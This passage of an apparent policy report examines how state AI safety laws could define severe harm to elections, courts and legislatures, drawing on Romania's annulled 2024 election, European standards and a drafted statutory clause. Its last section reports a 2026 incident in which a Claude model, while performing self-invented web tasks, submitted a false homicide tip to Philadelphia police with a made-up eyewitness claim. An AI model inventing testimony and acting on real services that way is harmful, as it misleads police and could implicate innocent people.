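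US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a program in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI. It defines an "adverse AI incident" to include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". An incident therefore doesn't have to cause casualties, and a scheme that kept people from voting might count as an erosion of civil liberties.

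The bill does not name elections, courts or legislatures, and "significant erosion" would be hard to apply to a single event. If a model deceived 3,000 voters in one city, its developer and the government could reasonably disagree about whether civil liberties had eroded. The wording might be acceptable for choosing what a public testing program studies, but it would be too uncertain to trigger a 72-hour report.

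### How developers classify manipulation

OpenAI's original safety framework tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, but the April 2025 version removed persuasion as a tracked category. The company said it would address the danger in other ways, including by restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse. The April 2025 version defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Like the test in SB 53, this definition relies on casualties and dollars, but its thresholds are much higher.

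Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The category covered models that could be misused to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. The expected harm had to be severe, so the category did not cover every persuasive chatbot or misleading political message.

At least one developer's framework, the *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) hosted by the research organization METR, follows the European Code closely. Its four main risk categories are cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and it defines systemic risk to include large-scale harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole.

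Because of these differences, two companies could release equally persuasive models and only one might test for manipulation under its main safety framework. OpenAI's signature on the Code reduces the difference in Europe, but California's definition of catastrophic risk gives the state little basis for requiring the same assessment. A company can also drop a voluntary category when it revises its framework. A state could prevent that by copying the manipulation category into law, but it would first have to decide how much manipulation is severe enough to be covered.

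### The test cases under the borrowed laws

The table shows how four of these tests would apply to the six test cases if an American state adapted each test to cover its own institutions and removed the requirements of an agreement and a foreign power.

| Case | Obstruction by deceit | British interference offense | US test for significant cyber incidents | EU serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
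| 1. Wrong date | Arguable, since the polls still open | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| 2. Altered roll | Only if the consultant intended it | Possibly, if he was reckless | Probably | Arguable |
| 3. Clogged court | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| 4. Invented constituents | Probably | Yes | No | Probably not |
| 5. Slow decline | No | Only for some stories | No | No |
| 6. Riot | If he meant to stop the count | If he intended or risked disruption | No | Probably |

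The riot is the easiest case for the European reporting rule because one serious injury is enough. But the rule covers the riot because of the physical harm, not the interrupted count.

A test based on deceit or a knowing falsehood would not cover the clogged court, because most of the people filing motions presumably believed that the cases their AI cited were real. To cover it, a legislature would have to define the harm by its effect on the court, regardless of what the filers intended.

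## Annulled elections and who is injured by a flawed one

In many countries, courts can annul an election, which voids it and requires officials to hold it again. Judges can rule that an election failed even if nobody died or lost money. A law on AI could use such a ruling to identify severe harm. Whether that would work depends on how judges reach the ruling and who may ask for it.

### When courts annul an election

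The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, sets out the usual European standard in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). A court should be able to annul an election if irregularities may have affected the outcome. If, in the altered-roll case, 2,000 people go home without voting and the winner leads by 1,500, their votes could have changed the result, so a judge could annul it. If the winner led by 50,000, the same 2,000 people would still have lost their votes, but the result would stand.

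Countries differ on how sure a judge must be that irregularities affected an election's result. Norway and Romania require this to be more likely than not. Germany's constitutional court requires only a concrete and "not entirely remote possibility."

Under a second standard, based on process, a vote doesn't count as an election if officials depart too far from the law, whoever would have won. Kenya's Supreme Court applied this standard in 2017, when it annulled a presidential election over failures in how officials transmitted and verified the results, without finding that the wrong candidate had won. Austria's test is formally about the outcome but is close to this one in practice, because breaking a rule meant to prevent manipulation is enough for annulment, even without evidence of manipulation.

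Since 2022, a separate emergency rule in Norway's constitution has let two-thirds of parliament order a new election if something extraordinary has prevented a significant portion of the electorate from voting. According to the Venice Commission, cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns can qualify. This rule suits the wrong-date case better than an outcome test does, because it depends on how many people could not vote rather than on the winner's margin. But a few thousand voters in a whole state might still be too few to be "significant".

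### Romania, November and December 2024

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on November 24, 2024, with 22.94 percent of the vote. Polls at the start of the month had put him below 1 percent. Elena Lasconi came second, and the two were due to meet in a run-off on December 8.

Two candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the first round. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on December 2. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence notes about the online campaign for Georgescu. On December 6 the court unanimously annulled the entire election on its own initiative. By then as many as 37,000 people had voted in the run-off at polling stations abroad, according to OSW's *Romania Constitutional Court annuls presidential election* (2024).

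The court did not find that officials had miscounted ballots. Its grounds, which Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process*, summarizes, all concerned the campaign:

- **Misinformed voters.** One candidate's supporters had exploited social media algorithms, and his campaign material lacked the labels that Romanian law requires on election advertising.
- **Unequal opportunity.** The candidate had gained an advantage through the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence.
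- **Undeclared money.** He had reported spending nothing, which contradicted the intelligence notes.

The court did not estimate how many votes any of this had changed. It relied on its general constitutional power to oversee presidential elections, although Romania's election law has a detailed provision on cancelling them. Legal criticism began at once, and Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning" in a state governed by the rule of law.

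### How strong was the evidence?

The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) describes a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Organizers used the messaging app Telegram to tell supporters which hashtags to use and how to get around TikTok's checks. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024), an outside investigation, also found that Telegram was an unofficial command hub for the campaign.

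The evidence about money is probably the strongest. TikTok confirmed to the authorities that one user paid $381,000 to accounts that promoted Georgescu in the month before the election. The payments make it hard to believe that the campaign cost nothing, though they do not prove that Georgescu arranged them.

The evidence of a fake network is weaker. TikTok examined 1,183 accounts that used one campaign hashtag and linked most of them to real people who had posted voluntarily. The intelligence service found that the accounts in the larger network did not share internet addresses, and took this as a sign of careful design, but thousands of unconnected people would normally have separate addresses too. The fact that 797 older accounts had been almost dormant until November 11 is more suspicious.

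The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* is further evidence against the theory. It found no artificial amplification on TikTok up to election day and reported that views surged to hundreds of millions after the vote. It also described about 130 accounts that had posted videos about the qualities of an ideal president, while Georgescu's name appeared in the comments, and compared this to a Russian operation in Ukraine. But Euronews (2024) reported that a company working for the National Liberal Party, one of Georgescu's opponents, had hired some 130 influencers for what appears to be the same campaign. The company said it would ask prosecutors to investigate whether someone had diverted the campaign.

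The intelligence service's note and the ministry's describe volunteers, paid promoters, suspected fake accounts and TikTok's recommendation system, but neither mentions artificial intelligence. TikTok's system uses machine learning, so the court's reference to AI had some basis, but a recommendation system is very different from a general-purpose model that writes text or makes videos on request. A Venice Commission declaration on digital technologies and AI, which the court cited, may have influenced its wording.

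Romania is therefore poor evidence that AI models can ruin an election, even though officials have presented it as a warning about AI. *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024* (Ilie, 2026) quotes the court's president as saying that the ruling drew the world's attention to the risks of digital technologies and AI. If SB 53 had covered annulled elections and applied to this one, probably no AI developer would have had anything to report.

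### The repeat election and later findings

Romania voted again in May 2025. The electoral authority had excluded Georgescu, and the Constitutional Court had upheld the exclusion. His ally George Simion won the first round but lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the pro-EU mayor of Bucharest. Online manipulation continued. DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova’s Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025) describes a network of inauthentic and apparently hijacked accounts that spread pro-Russian messages on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

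Georgescu had also complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the annulment rested on unsubstantiated accusations he had no chance to refute. In *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), the court rejected his application as inadmissible because the right to free elections in the European Convention on Human Rights covers the choice of a legislature, and Romania's president is not part of one. The judges therefore never considered whether the evidence justified the annulment.

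In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general, Alex Florența, said Russia had influenced the 2024 vote through a large-scale "hybrid war". According to Radio Generation's *Former Romanian presidential hopeful charged with coup attempt*, investigators counted more than 2,000 Facebook pages and over 20,000 automated TikTok accounts promoting Georgescu. Prosecutors charged him over an alleged coup attempt. No court has yet tested these accusations.

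A February 2026 staff report for the US House Judiciary Committee, however, cited internal documents in which TikTok told Romanian and European officials that it knew of no evidence that the 25,000 accounts had worked together, according to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*. Neither source is neutral, since the committee's Republican majority was arguing that Europe censors American speech and TikTok was defending its own conduct. Still, TikTok has better data on its accounts than anyone else. President Dan replied that Russian meddling was not limited to one platform, according to Dumitrescu's *US House of Representatives*.

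Two years after the ruling, Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026) noted that there was still no report explaining the annulment. The opposition party AUR published its own report in November 2026, but the presidency dismissed it as adding nothing to the legal debate.

### Austria's annulment over counting

Austria's Constitutional Court annulled the May 2016 presidential run-off mainly because officials had broken the rules for counting postal votes. It found no evidence of intentional fraud. Judges could examine the counting records, identify the districts where officials had broken the rules, and compare the number of ballots involved with the winner's margin. Alexander Van der Bellen, who had narrowly won in May, also won the repeat in December.

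The court's second ground is closer to the Romanian case. Officials had given early results to selected media before the last polling stations closed, and the figures spread on social media. According to Grabenwarter (2026), in *The integrity of the democratic process and judicial control*, the court assumed that this could have influenced voters. Nobody measured the effect, and the information did not have to be false. But releasing it broke a clear rule, so the court did not have to decide whether a political message was misleading.

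### The Venice Commission's conditions

After the Romanian ruling, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asked the Venice Commission when a court may cancel an election. The commission answered in January 2025 in general terms and declined to judge the Romanian facts. It treats annulment as a last resort, to be used only if the consequences would be less harmful than accepting the flawed result. Its main conditions are:

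1. Clearly established facts must prove irregularities so significant that they may have influenced the outcome. Proof that they did influence it would be too much to ask.
2. A court should act on its own initiative only in exceptional circumstances, under clear legal rules, and must explain the evidence that convinced it.
3. The people affected, including candidates who would lose their place, must be able to present evidence and arguments.
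4. The decision must identify the violations precisely and must not rest solely on classified intelligence.
5. Where possible, the court should annul only the results in the areas affected.

Many small irregularities can together justify annulment. The "single incident" wording in SB 53, by contrast, might require 50 small attacks on one election to be judged separately.

The commission considers it especially hard to prove that violations in an online campaign affected the result, because the number of voters they swayed is unknown. If officials lose ballots or count some twice, a court can compare the number with the margin, or compare the result with those at similar polling stations. The commission still wants courts to be able to annul elections for gross campaign violations, since otherwise campaign rules would have little force.

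The commission separates what a campaign says from how it pays for and labels its messages. Political claims usually fall under freedom of expression, and the commission found it "hard to see" how the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulment, though hidden funding and unlabeled advertising can justify it. Popularity online is not a violation in itself, and judges must be careful about attributing a supporter's posts to the candidate.

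By these standards, the undeclared money was the Romanian court's strongest ground for annulment and the misinformation its weakest. The court seems not to have met the third condition, if Georgescu is right that he had no chance to respond. Declassifying the notes made them public, but they contained mostly the agencies' conclusions and little of the data outsiders would need to check them.

In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that there was credible evidence of Russian interference in British democracy. It still found no violation of the right to free elections, partly because, as Grabenwarter explains, the effect of disinformation on voters is so hard to establish. Britain therefore had wide discretion in choosing its response.

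### Who may claim an injury?

An American federal court will not hear a case unless the person suing has standing, which requires a personal stake in the dispute. A complaint that the government broke the law is not enough if every other citizen could make it. Complaints about harm to elections are often of this kind.

The US Supreme Court's *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026) concerned an Illinois law under which officials count mail-in ballots that arrive up to two weeks after election day if voters sent them in time. Michael Bost, a Republican congressman, argued that this conflicts with federal law. Lower courts dismissed his case because he had not shown an injury. He had won his last election with 75 percent of the vote, so a few late ballots were unlikely to defeat him.

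On January 14, 2026, seven of the nine justices held that Bost could sue. They did not decide whether the Illinois law was valid, and they disagreed about what his injury was.

| Justices | What counts as the injury | Could Bost sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh | Losing a fair process and an accurate result | Yes |
| Barrett, Kagan | Paying people to watch two more weeks of counting | Yes |
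| Jackson, Sotomayor | A substantial risk of losing the race, money or reputation, which Bost had not shown | No |

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that candidates suffer "win or lose" when the process departs from the law. If a state chose its winner by flipping a coin, the favorite and the outsider would both lose the chance to compete for the people's support. He added that if candidates had to show that a rule might defeat them, many would wait to sue until just before the election or even after the count, when a court order does the most damage.

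Roberts also treated lost public confidence as part of the injury, and he did not require a poll to prove it. He argued that people who doubt a result because of unlawful votes also doubt the winner, whose job depends on their support.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the majority had created a special rule for candidates. She preferred to base Bost's standing on an ordinary financial injury, the money his campaign had spent on poll watchers. Roberts replied that, under her approach, a candidate who paid a poll watcher a penny could sue but one who used volunteers could not.

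Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued that fair elections belong to voters at least as much as to candidates, so unfairness alone cannot be an injury personal to a candidate. She warned that someone who lost in a landslide could now challenge a rule that had not affected the result. Her point about voters is strong, but it implies that an unfair process can injure so many people that nobody can sue over the unfairness itself, which many people would find odd.

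Tokaji (2026), the dean of the University of Wisconsin Law School, agrees that the decision departs from earlier law but welcomes it. He criticizes Barrett's approach because it diminishes injuries that "can't be measured in dollars and cents". The same criticism applies to the casualty-and-dollar test. Five justices have now accepted that a flawed election is a real injury even if it neither makes a candidate lose nor costs them money.

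### Voters, and claims against a company

*Bost* does little to help voters sue. Bost first argued that late ballots also diluted his own vote, but he dropped that claim before the case reached the Supreme Court. The majority described voters' interest in an accurate count as "general", which suggests that a voter could not sue over unfairness alone. A voter turned away by officials because of an altered roll is in a better position to sue, since she personally lost her vote. Someone who stayed home after a false call could probably make the same argument.

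Claims against an AI company are more doubtful. The majority limited its holding to candidates who challenge rules on counting votes, and a fake telephone call is not such a rule. A judge might extend the reasoning, because a candidate loses a fair process whether an official or an outsider spoils it. Or the judge might confine *Bost* to claims against the government, which, unlike a software company, has a duty to run elections lawfully.

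Even if a judge accepted the candidate's injury, federal standing rules would also require the candidate to trace it to the developer and show that a ruling could remedy it. Tracing it could be difficult in the wrong-date case because the campaign worker's own decision comes between the developer and the voters. A candidate with standing would still need to identify a law that the developer had broken.

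These problems matter less for SB 53 and the RAISE Act as they stand, because the state attorney general enforces both laws and does not have to be a victim to sue. The problems would matter if a legislature wanted to let candidates or voters sue. The constitutional limits in *Bost* apply only to federal courts, so a state could let more people sue in its own courts.

### An official finding in place of a casualty count

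A legislature could treat an annulled election as severe harm, just as it now treats 51 deaths or serious injuries. Judges would use existing law to decide whether the election had failed, so neither an AI company nor an attorney general would have to invent a measure of damage to democracy.

The finding comes late, however: Romania's court ruled 12 days after the first round, and Austria's took from May to July. If a developer had to report only after a court annulled an election, the state might first learn about the misuse from the newspapers. Such a rule would also exclude serious interference whenever the winner's margin was large. In the mayoral race, 3,000 people gave up on voting and their candidate lost by 400, so a court could well annul the result. If she had lost by 10,000, the messages would have kept the same people from voting, but a court using the outcome standard would have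 let the result stand.

Annulment can also damage confidence in the institution it is meant to protect. Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025) reported that the ruling had gravely affected Romanians' trust in the democratic process, though that effect is hard to separate from the campaign's. Some of the anger is plainly about the court. Digi24's *Elena Lasconi, la doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale* (2026) reports that Lasconi, who lost her place in the run-off, calls the annulment the most wretched violation of democracy in Romania. Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Constitutional Court, told Novacovici and Hera in *Fost președinte CCR* (2026) that it remains a black stain on the court's history. It would be unfair to hold a developer responsible for distrust caused by a poorly explained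 ruling.

Annulment therefore works better as one way to establish severe harm than as the only way. Before releasing a model, a developer could assess whether someone could use it to cause irregularities serious enough to justify annulment. After an incident, the developer could report the misuse promptly, and the state could raise the severity level if a court later ordered a new election.

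## How a legal test for institutional harm could be written

Annulment covers only some failed elections and no failures of courts or legislatures, so a law that protected all three would need to list more events. The clause below is an illustration with placeholder numbers, and no legislature has proposed it.

### Building the clause

The clause has to begin by naming the functions it protects. If it protected "democracy" in general, companies would not know what to test for, and almost any political dispute might qualify. Narrower functions are easier to check: letting eligible people vote, certifying the result on time, hearing cases within legal deadlines, deciding them on real law and evidence, and holding the legislative votes that the law requires. The list has to cover voting as well as the work of election officials, or it would miss the case in which voters are given the wrong election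 date.

The test then needs to specify what event counts as a failure, preferably one that leaves a public record, such as an annulled election, a missed certification, a suspended court sitting or a vacated (canceled) decision. Otherwise the state and the developer would argue about whether someone had "undermined" the institution.

Some of these events are minor, so the clause also needs a minimum extent or duration. If a single vacated order were enough, the clause would cover the Georgia divorce case, where an appeals court corrected the error. A fixed number alone works poorly for elections, because 1,000 lost votes are a much larger share of the total in a small county than in Los Angeles.

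A court that hears both the developer and the officials concerned is a better choice to decide whether the event occurred and why than the developer or an attorney general. The developer would have a reason to find nothing, and an attorney general is usually an elected politician with a party. The court's finding would later settle how severe the event was. Until then, a developer would report under New York's present standard, once it had enough facts to reasonably believe that someone had used its model in this way.

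Finally, the clause must require a link between the model and the harm. Without one, a developer would be liable for any failed election in which a candidate had used its chatbot to write speeches. The phrase "materially contribute" in the present laws provides part of this link, and a list of covered conduct provides the rest. The list below is based on what the model did, regardless of what its user intended, so that it can cover the example of the court clogged by honest filers.

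Put together, the clause might read:

A statute could define "severe institutional harm" as any of the following events, if a court finds that a frontier model materially contributed to it through covered conduct, in one incident or in several with a common cause: (a) a court annuls an election, or officials miss the legal deadline for certifying one; (b) at least 1,000 eligible voters, or 5 percent of a county's registered voters if that is fewer, lose the chance to cast a ballot that counts; (c) a court suspends its sittings for five working days, or for 30 days misses legal deadlines at more than twice its average rate in a fixed three-year period; (d) courts vacate ten or more decisions in a year because the decisions relied on invented law or evidence; or (e) a legislature cannot hold a sitting or vote that the law requires for five working days. "Covered conduct" would mean entering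 or altering official records or systems without authority; giving false information about when, where, how or whether a person may vote; making a false recording of a public official that someone presents as real; or supplying invented law or evidence for use in court.

The three-year period in (c) is fixed to keep the baseline from drifting. For duties before release, the law could reuse its existing test of whether there is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will contribute to such an event.

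### The six test cases under the clause

| Case | Failure event | Covered conduct | Does the clause apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong date | (b) | False date, cloned official | Yes, if the calls kept 1,000 people from voting |
| 2. Altered roll | (b) | Break-in | Probably |
| 3. Clogged court | (c), if the rate doubles | Invented law | Only if the invented cases caused the delay |
| 4. Invented constituents | None | None | No |
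| 5. Slow decline | None | In some stories | No |
| 6. Riot | (a), if officials certify late | False recording | Only if the count fails |

The altered roll might not meet the test, because American voters whose names are missing can usually cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they have checked whether the person is eligible. If officials later counted nearly all of these ballots, fewer than 1,000 people might have lost their vote. In the example of the clogged court, the developer could argue that the same number of honest motions would also have caused the delay.

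The test does not cover letters from invented constituents, which is a real weakness. A legislature could add fake letters to the covered conduct, but the test would still require a failure event, and the vote on the bill was valid. The only event that might qualify is a changed vote, and a court would then have to decide why three legislators voted as they did. Legislatures may do better to verify a sample of their mail.

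The clause would also cover cases it should not. Suppose a polling place floods the night before an election. A county clerk types in the replacement address, gets the street number wrong, and has a model turn it into a notice in six languages. The notice sends 1,100 people to the wrong building, and they miss the vote. The clause applies because the model gave false information about where to vote and enough people lost their chance to do so. But the mistake was the clerk's, and no test of the model before release would have prevented it. Requiring an intent to deceive would exclude this case, but it would also exclude the clogged court. A narrower fix would exempt information that an election office supplied in good faith.

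### How Dutch and Norwegian planners score harm to democracy

The clause sets a threshold but provides no way to rank failures by severity. Some governments already grade harm to institutions, alongside deaths and financial losses, in national risk assessments that help them decide which disasters to prepare for.

ANV's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), the scoring manual of a Dutch network of research institutes and intelligence services, includes a criterion for damage to the democratic constitutional state. Analysts judge whether a scenario impairs political representation, public administration, public order and security, independent courts, or constitutional rights such as the vote. They rate each impairment as limited or considerable. The scenario's class, from A (limited) to E (catastrophic), depends on how many of the five it impairs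 and how badly.

| Overall degree | 1 or 2 impaired | 3 or 4 impaired | All 5 impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited: none considerably | A | B | C |
| Average: fewer than half considerably | – | C | D |
| Considerable: at least half considerably | C | D | E |

Two corrections then apply to the class. It rises by one if every impairment is limited but lasts more than six months, and it becomes E if four of the five are considerably impaired.

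The manual uses the same letters for deaths and costs. Fifty-one deaths are class B, and $1 billion in costs is class C. Considerable impairment of the courts alone is also class C, so Dutch planners rank it as more serious than the 51 deaths that California and New York treat as catastrophic.

Norway's Directorate for Civil Protection (DSB) uses a simpler method. According to its *Risk Analysis at a Societal Level*, experts rate how far an event has each of four characteristics, from 0 (not present) to 3 (to a great extent), and average the ratings. An American state applying this scale to itself could plausibly score the altered roll as follows.

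| Characteristic | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens the work of elected bodies | 1 | A few seats are in doubt |
| Threatens the work of key institutions, such as the administration and courts | 2 | The election office cannot tell who may vote |
| Violates key values, such as democracy | 3 | The attack is on the vote itself |
| Violates individuals' security and integrity | 1 | Someone tampered with their records |

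The average is 1.75, which rounds to 1.8. Classes A to E begin at 1.0, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6, so the altered roll is in class C. On DSB's scale for deaths, class C covers 21 to 100 deaths. By this measure, the altered roll is about as serious as an accident that kills 51 people, although SB 53 would count only the accident toward its severity test.

That result could easily change. If the experts gave key institutions 1 instead of 2, the average would be 1.5 and the case would fall to class B. Under the Dutch manual, the incident might not score at all, because an impairment must be structural, meaning more than incidental, and officials could restore the roll within weeks. If analysts accepted it as a limited impairment, it would be class A. Two careful governments could therefore give the same incident anything from no score to one in the middle of the scale. DSB handles such disagreement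 by bringing 20 to 40 specialists together for a seminar and then making the final assessment itself. This process is sensible for emergency planning but poorly suited to deciding whether a company broke the law.

Neither method has been used much on elections. DSB's *Analyses of Crisis Scenarios 2019* (2019) covers 25 scenarios, including a pandemic, a school shooting and two cyberattacks, but no attack on an election. A scale from the Dutch institute Clingendael relies more heavily on trust. Its higher grades require regular conflict between groups, or almost no trust in politicians and institutions, in some or nearly all EU countries, so a spoiled county election would not register.

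Norway's DSB also converts the classes to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points and adds up the points across ten kinds of harm. An event with the worst possible score for democracy and no other effects would get 16 points, which is rated "small" overall. An event with more than 300 deaths and no other effects would get the same total. Gomez and colleagues warn that putting such different harms on one scale involves a value judgment. A state can avoid making that judgment by grading institutional harm separately.

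For that purpose a different Dutch scale is a better model. When people lack water, food or shelter, ANV's manual plots the number affected against how long the shortage lasts. A grid for votes and court cases could use the share affected, and whether anyone put the problem right in time:

| Share of voters or cases affected | Corrected in time | Corrected late | Never corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
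| Under 1% | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| 1% to 10% | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Over 10% | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

Suppose all 30,000 people on the altered roll lose their vote, in a county with 600,000 registered voters (5 percent). If a judge orders a new election, the harm is level 3. If the winner's lead was too large for a court to annul the result, those people never get their votes back, and the harm is level 4. An annulment standard based on the outcome would treat the second case as less serious.

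### Three designs, and how a developer would forecast each

The illustrative clause is an event test. A state could instead monitor rates, set a normal range for each court and election office, and investigate when a rate falls outside it. Part (c) uses a little of this design. Alternatively, the state could require developers to assess risks to public institutions without defining any threshold, much as the European Code of Practice does for manipulation.

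| Design | What the developer forecasts | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event test | The chance of a defined failure | Wrong date, altered roll | Misses gradual harm |
| Monitored rate | Its model's share of a change in the rate | Clogged court | No developer sees the whole rate |
| Duty to assess, no threshold | Ways the model could do harm | All six, in principle | A company can find no risk and be hard to contradict |

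Since SB 53 and the RAISE Act require assessments before any harm occurs, each design depends on an accurate forecast. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies a method to cyberattacks that a developer could adapt for an event test. The developer would calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. Harm can be measured in any unit chosen in advance, such as lost votes.

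The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that without AI there would be 10 attempts a year to break into county voter rolls, each with a 1 percent chance of success, and that each success would prevent 10,000 people from voting. With the new model, there would be 20 attempts a year, each with a 2 percent chance of success.

Without AI: 10 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1,000 lost votes a year

With the model: 20 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 4,000 lost votes a year

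The model adds 3,000 expected lost votes. Anterola and colleagues also adjust for how the developer releases a model. If giving it only to vetted customers cut the added harm to a quarter, it would add 750 expected lost votes. The chance of at least one success in a year is more useful for an event test. If the attempts are independent, the model raises that chance from about 10 percent to 33 percent.

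The number of attempts is the least certain input to a risk estimate. DSB refuses to estimate the likelihood of deliberate acts, mainly because that likelihood can change quickly. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any numerical threshold, and public evidence of AI attacks on election offices is also limited. The chance that an attempt succeeds is easier to study. Researchers already test models on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. A developer could run a similar test on a copy of a voter-registration system and report the results for different assumed numbers of attempts.

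A legal test based on a monitored rate needs a different kind of forecast. For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure progress, establish its trend and ask whether a new model breaks that trend, rather than modeling specific harms. To apply this to courts, a developer could test how often its model invents citations when a user asks for a motion. If users file 2,000 motions drafted by the model each month and 5 percent contain an invented case, the model adds 100 bad motions a month, and an upgrade that halves the error rate removes 50 of them. But the developer cannot tell whether a particular court will fall behind, because that also depends on every other model and on the court's staff. The state would have to add up the developers' figures and compare them with the court's own.

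A duty with no threshold would not require the developer to estimate a probability. The developer would describe how someone could use the model against an election or a court, test whether it would work, and explain its safeguards. This fits SB 53 most easily, since the law already lets companies define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The duty would also cover the invented constituents, which the event test does not.

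A law would probably work best if it required the open-ended assessment before release and applied the event test to incidents afterwards. Courts and election offices can monitor rates themselves.

### Objections

Critics would call any such clause vague, and some existing ones are. Gomez and colleagues observe that a developer cannot apply the European rule on fundamental-rights obligations until it has worked out what a breach would look like in its own data. Officials can more easily identify a missed certification deadline, which has a fixed date, or lost votes, which they can count. "Materially contributed" remains vague, but present laws already use it. "Share a cause" adds a new uncertainty, and a regulator would have to illustrate it with examples.

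Partisan control of the finding is a more serious worry. A party that has just lost an election might want a ruling that AI was to blame. Giving the decision to a court helps, but many American states elect their judges, some of them under party labels. The wording of the test matters as much as who applies it. Under ANV's manual, the courts are considerably impaired if a substantial part of parliament questions how judges do their work. An American official applying that definition would have to judge legislators' speeches. The clause avoids this by relying on dates, counts and existing rulings. Its finding also would not change who won the election, which lowers the stakes, though a losing candidate could still quote it.

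Lawful persuasion falls outside the clause because changing voters' minds is not a failure event. A chatbot could win 100,000 votes for a candidate, even with misleading claims about taxes, without triggering the clause. Because of the First Amendment, the definition of covered conduct does not include political opinions, and its item on false recordings would be the most open to challenge. The remaining danger is that a company might be too cautious and have its model refuse all questions about elections, even about where to vote. The law can reduce that incentive by penalizing developers for failing to assess or report, rather than for the misuse itself.

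Developers also cannot observe most of the harm. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry": developers see the early signs but have the least incentive to report them, while the people who could judge the harm never see those signs. The clause can therefore have the developer report the conduct and the election office count the affected voters. The two need to share information in both directions, because a developer often won't recognize that an innocent-looking request mattered until a county describes the incident.

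### The case for keeping the numerical test

A defender of the present definition can cite SB 53 itself. The enacted text, reproduced in the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), directs the Department of Technology, when it reviews which developers the law covers, to consider whether companies can apply a definition early and simply and whether outsiders can verify it. A definition based on a count of deaths or dollars also meets these criteria.

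The casualty test also helps small safety teams focus, because a team that must study clogged courts has less time to study biological weapons. Deaths from an engineered disease are permanent, whereas a county can repeat an election. Other laws already punish people who hack voter rolls or lie to courts. California, New York and Illinois also share essentially one definition, so a state that departs from it would make companies prepare a second set of assessments and might give Congress another reason to override all the state laws.

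The most serious concern is that the law could give governments political leverage over AI companies. Once a law covers harm to elections, a government has a legal reason to ask what AI models tell voters. A law that measures harm only by deaths gives officials no comparable excuse to examine political speech. An administration that disliked a company could demand its election assessments, question its judgments and threaten penalties in the middle of a campaign.

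Together, these arguments are strong enough to justify leaving the definition of catastrophic risk as it is and putting institutional harm in a separate definition with lighter duties. They are weakest against a very small addition, in which a state would keep only part (b) of the clause and limit it to unauthorized access to official records. Of the six test cases, this would cover only the altered roll. It would involve no political speech, and it would apply to a kind of attack that developers already have to study. It would also have a numerical threshold of 1,000 voters, in keeping with the existing thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion.

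## Identifying the model behind a piece of content or an action

Source attribution means showing which model produced a piece of content or took an action. Even an addition to the law that covered only the altered voter roll would depend on it, because somebody would have to show that a frontier model broke into the database. A county clerk who finds 30,000 changed records cannot tell from the records whether one did. Attribution can also settle whether SB 53 or the RAISE Act applies, since a model below the computing threshold could do the same damage.

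Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that what an investigator can show depends mostly on what she can examine. A developer can study the model's weights and training data. A business that uses someone else's model has its own records of requests and replies. A regulator who arrives afterwards may have only the output, so her conclusions will be less certain. Developers also have no standard procedure for giving evidence to outsiders.

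### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Logs are usually the best evidence. A developer's log can record what a user asked, what the model replied and, for an agent, which websites it visited and which forms it submitted. If an entry matches a document word for word and dates from just before the document appeared, there is little doubt about where the text came from.

At about 11:30 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging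 in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

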